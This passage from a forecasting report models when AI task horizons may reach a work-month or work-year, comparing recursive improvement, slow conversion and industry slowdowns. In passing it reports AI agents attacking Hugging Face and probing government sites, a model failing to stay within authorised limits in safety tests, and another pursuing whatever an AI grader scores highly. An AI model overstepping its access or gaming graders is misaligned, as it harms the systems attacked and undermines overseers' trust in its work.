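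Results from several models would be more informative than a single result. Under recursive improvement, the fourth doubling, from 320 to 640 hours, takes only 2.2 months. If successive models kept reaching longer horizons sooner than a 3.6-month doubling time predicts, that would be evidence of recursive improvement even if each horizon were imprecise, as long as METR had not changed the tasks in between.

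### How the inputs change the dates

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the wait in months from September 2026.

| Change | Base case: work-month | Base case: work-year | Recursive: work-month | Recursive: work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Start at 20 hours | 11.0 | 23.9 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Start at 80 hours | 3.8 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| First doubling takes 4.6 months | 9.5 | 26.0 | 8.7 | 18.4 |
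| Each doubling takes 5 percent less time | – | – | 7.2 | 18.1 |
| Each doubling takes 25 percent less time | – | – | 6.4 | 11.6 |

The date when AI reaches a work-month depends more on the starting horizon than on which of these two scenarios is used. If the 40-hour starting horizon had an interval proportionally as wide as that of Opus 4.6, the base-case date could be earlier than September 2026 or as late as September 2027.

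Under recursive improvement, the date when AI reaches work-year tasks depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the last. The main table uses an assumed 15 percent. The measured decrease since o1 was about 6 percent per doubling, and even that could be noise. At 5 percent, recursive improvement would bring the work-year date forward by only about two months, which METR's measurements could easily miss. The date would clearly distinguish the two scenarios only if doubling times started to shrink much faster than they have so far.

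METR tentatively found no major limit on Anthropic's progress, but the finding covers only the 12 months to November 2027. The horizon reaches a work-year that month under recursive improvement, and about six months later in the base case.

### Where slow conversion would appear

Slow conversion has the same test horizons as the base case, so those horizons cannot reveal it. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be how far progress on work a program can check carries over to work that is harder to judge. Data on real work could answer that question, and OpenAI's success rates are the best public series so far.

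In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of tasks of 4 to 8 hours by themselves. Suppose the fitted success curve keeps its slope and moves towards longer tasks.

| Doubling time on real work | Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks, April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 54% | 71% |
| 7 months | 44% | 54% |

The first row corresponds to a constant gap if test horizons also double every 3.6 months, and the second to a widening gap. After six months the rates in the two rows differ by 10 percentage points, but a change in the tasks researchers delegate could produce a difference that large by itself. After a year they differ by 17 points, so two more updates from OpenAI could provide considerable evidence of which row is more accurate, if the company keeps its method the same.

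A model can also get better at hard problems and worse to work with. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from late November, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He also found that it tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would score highly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. One reviewer and the reactions he collected are much weaker evidence than a success rate, but a benchmark score wouldn't show the problem he describes.

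### Fast progress inside AI companies and a slow economy outside

Recursive improvement and slow conversion can happen together, because AI companies can speed up their own research before most other organisations change how they work. AI companies already use their own products far more than even an enthusiastic customer does. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges outside developers, up 62 percent from September. The business-software company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in all of April.

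How the two scenarios combine depends on whether progress on real work also accelerates. The table keeps the September starting point and Naam's gap.

| Growth on tests | Growth on real work | Work-month of real work | Work-year of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | Stays 33 times behind | November 2028 | November 2029 |
| Each doubling 15 percent shorter | Stays 33 times behind | January 2028 | May 2028 |
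| Each doubling 15 percent shorter | Doubles every 3.6 months | November 2028 | November 2029 |

In the second row, the horizon makes up the 33-fold gap more quickly because later doublings are shorter. The horizon on real work reaches a work-year in the same month that the test horizon does in the base case. In the third row, AI progress accelerates only on work that programs can check. The gap triples to about 100-fold by November 2027, when the test horizon reaches a work-year, and users outside the AI companies don't benefit from the acceleration.

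Naam's figures complicate this picture because they come from inside OpenAI and Google. He points out that the work in question is improving AI itself. If agents can manage only short research tasks, they may not speed up research enough to make each doubling shorter. But they might still do so by working with people, since a researcher who can quickly spot failures gains even from agents that often fail.

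Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to spending. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who reach a similar result but leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. If they are right, progress will return to roughly the base case once spending can no longer accelerate.

No AI company has published good evidence on both the speed of feedback and the gap between tests and real work. The best evidence of fast feedback comes from Anthropic, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data on real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company can double its pace despite a large gap between tests and real work.

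Outside these companies, adoption delays soon obscure the difference between the scenarios. Even if AI with a work-year horizon were usable at once, a software firm that needs ten months to benefit from it would do so in September 2028 under recursive improvement and in March 2029 in the base case. Slower industries would hardly notice the six-month difference. Faster, Please! argued in May, after the result for Mythos Preview, that a new autonomy record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Weak productivity figures in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence against recursive improvement, and a very long test horizon would not reliably indicate an economic boom.

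### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also allows for different economic results at the same level of AI ability. The office, which advises the UK government, rated possible futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and job losses to AI. It then combined the ratings into five scenarios, grouped by how fast AI progresses.

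| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | How the economy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats experts at checkable work, but not at open-ended tasks | Wide use with little autonomy; minimal effect on growth |
| Open Frontier | The same | More use, helped by cheap models that anyone can download; modest effect on growth |
| Augmented Growth | Most tasks that a remote worker could do | People stay involved in most tasks; an economic boom |
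| Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | Rapid adoption; AI replaces many workers |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Rivalry between the US and China hastens adoption; many people lose their jobs |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have a capability rating of 1, but their adoption ratings are 1 and about 3, respectively. The two middle scenarios also have equal capability but differ in how much people delegate.

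Of the government's five scenarios, Slow Burn is the closest to slow conversion. In it, AI writes nearly all code and finishes software tasks faster than an experienced person, but skilled people remain better at setting goals, negotiating and judging sensitive questions. The time horizon METR measures could therefore be very long even in the government's least dramatic scenario. Legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition limit the economic effect.

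Progress in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier slows only after 2028, too late to delay a work-year horizon in the base case. But if the horizon were doubling every seven months and the growth rate halved from January 2029, the work-year date would slip from December 2029 to around the end of 2030.

Take-Off resembles recursive improvement but is slower than the illustration above, in which the horizon would pass any length by September 2028. It is also slower than the November forecast from AI Futures Project. The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are, and says the higher-capability ones are not extrapolations from METR's data or any other single benchmark.

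None of the five combines the fastest AI progress with slow adoption. The office generally assumes that people will use more capable AI more because it will be more reliable and more trusted. It acknowledges as a limitation that laws, organisations or restricted access could keep adoption low even if capability is high. Given the evidence from hospitals, courts and older software, that combination deserves its own scenario, at least for the first few years after a take-off.

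### Deliberate slowdown

The UK scenarios leave out intervention by the UK government, and most other forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Companies or governments might do so, and any of the dates above would then be later.

OpenAI paused or delayed training several times in 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

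Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. But GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by late November, so the public waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new model.

A two-week pause is nearly as long as the 18-day gap between the recursive-improvement and base-case dates for work-month tasks, but it hardly affects the dates for work-year tasks. It has even less effect on the best available horizon if other companies keep working. Cancelling a release delays what outsiders can measure and use, but the developer may still be able to use the model in its own research.

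A slowdown changes the work-year date substantially only if it covers the whole industry and either lasts a long time or recurs. The next table gives the wait in months from September 2026.

| Industry-wide slowdown | Base case: work-month | Base case: work-year | Recursive: work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 20 | 14 |
| One three-month pause in early 2027 | 10 | 23 | 17 |
| Half the pace from January 2027 | 11 | 37 | 25 |
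| A wait of 2 to 3 months added to every 6 months of work | 10 to 11 | 27 to 30 | 19 to 22 |

The last row approximates Anthropic's proposal for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, assuming that the wait applies to every new model, that each model otherwise takes six months, and that companies make no progress while they wait, though they probably would make some. Data centres already under construction would open during a pause, so the first models trained afterwards could recover part of the lost time.

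The Government Office for Science expects that companies could still gain by finding new ways to integrate AI into products and work, even if progress at the frontier slowed sharply. AI's performance in real work would then catch up somewhat with its performance on tests, and the conversion lag would shrink.

Companies that agree to slow down also need a way to check one another's progress. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the company trains it for particular uses. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it would miss improvements from later reinforcement learning, which may have contributed much of the recent growth in horizons. The test horizon could therefore keep rising under a limit on perplexity alone. The same post covers a second essay on pacing by Dario Amodei,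 with a five-part proposal for legislation.

Forecasts of rapid progress may make a slowdown more likely. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The blogger puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and notes that a pause or a slower pace would lengthen these timelines. If governments or companies act on such warnings, an arrival later than forecast would not show that the forecasters misjudged how fast AI could have advanced.
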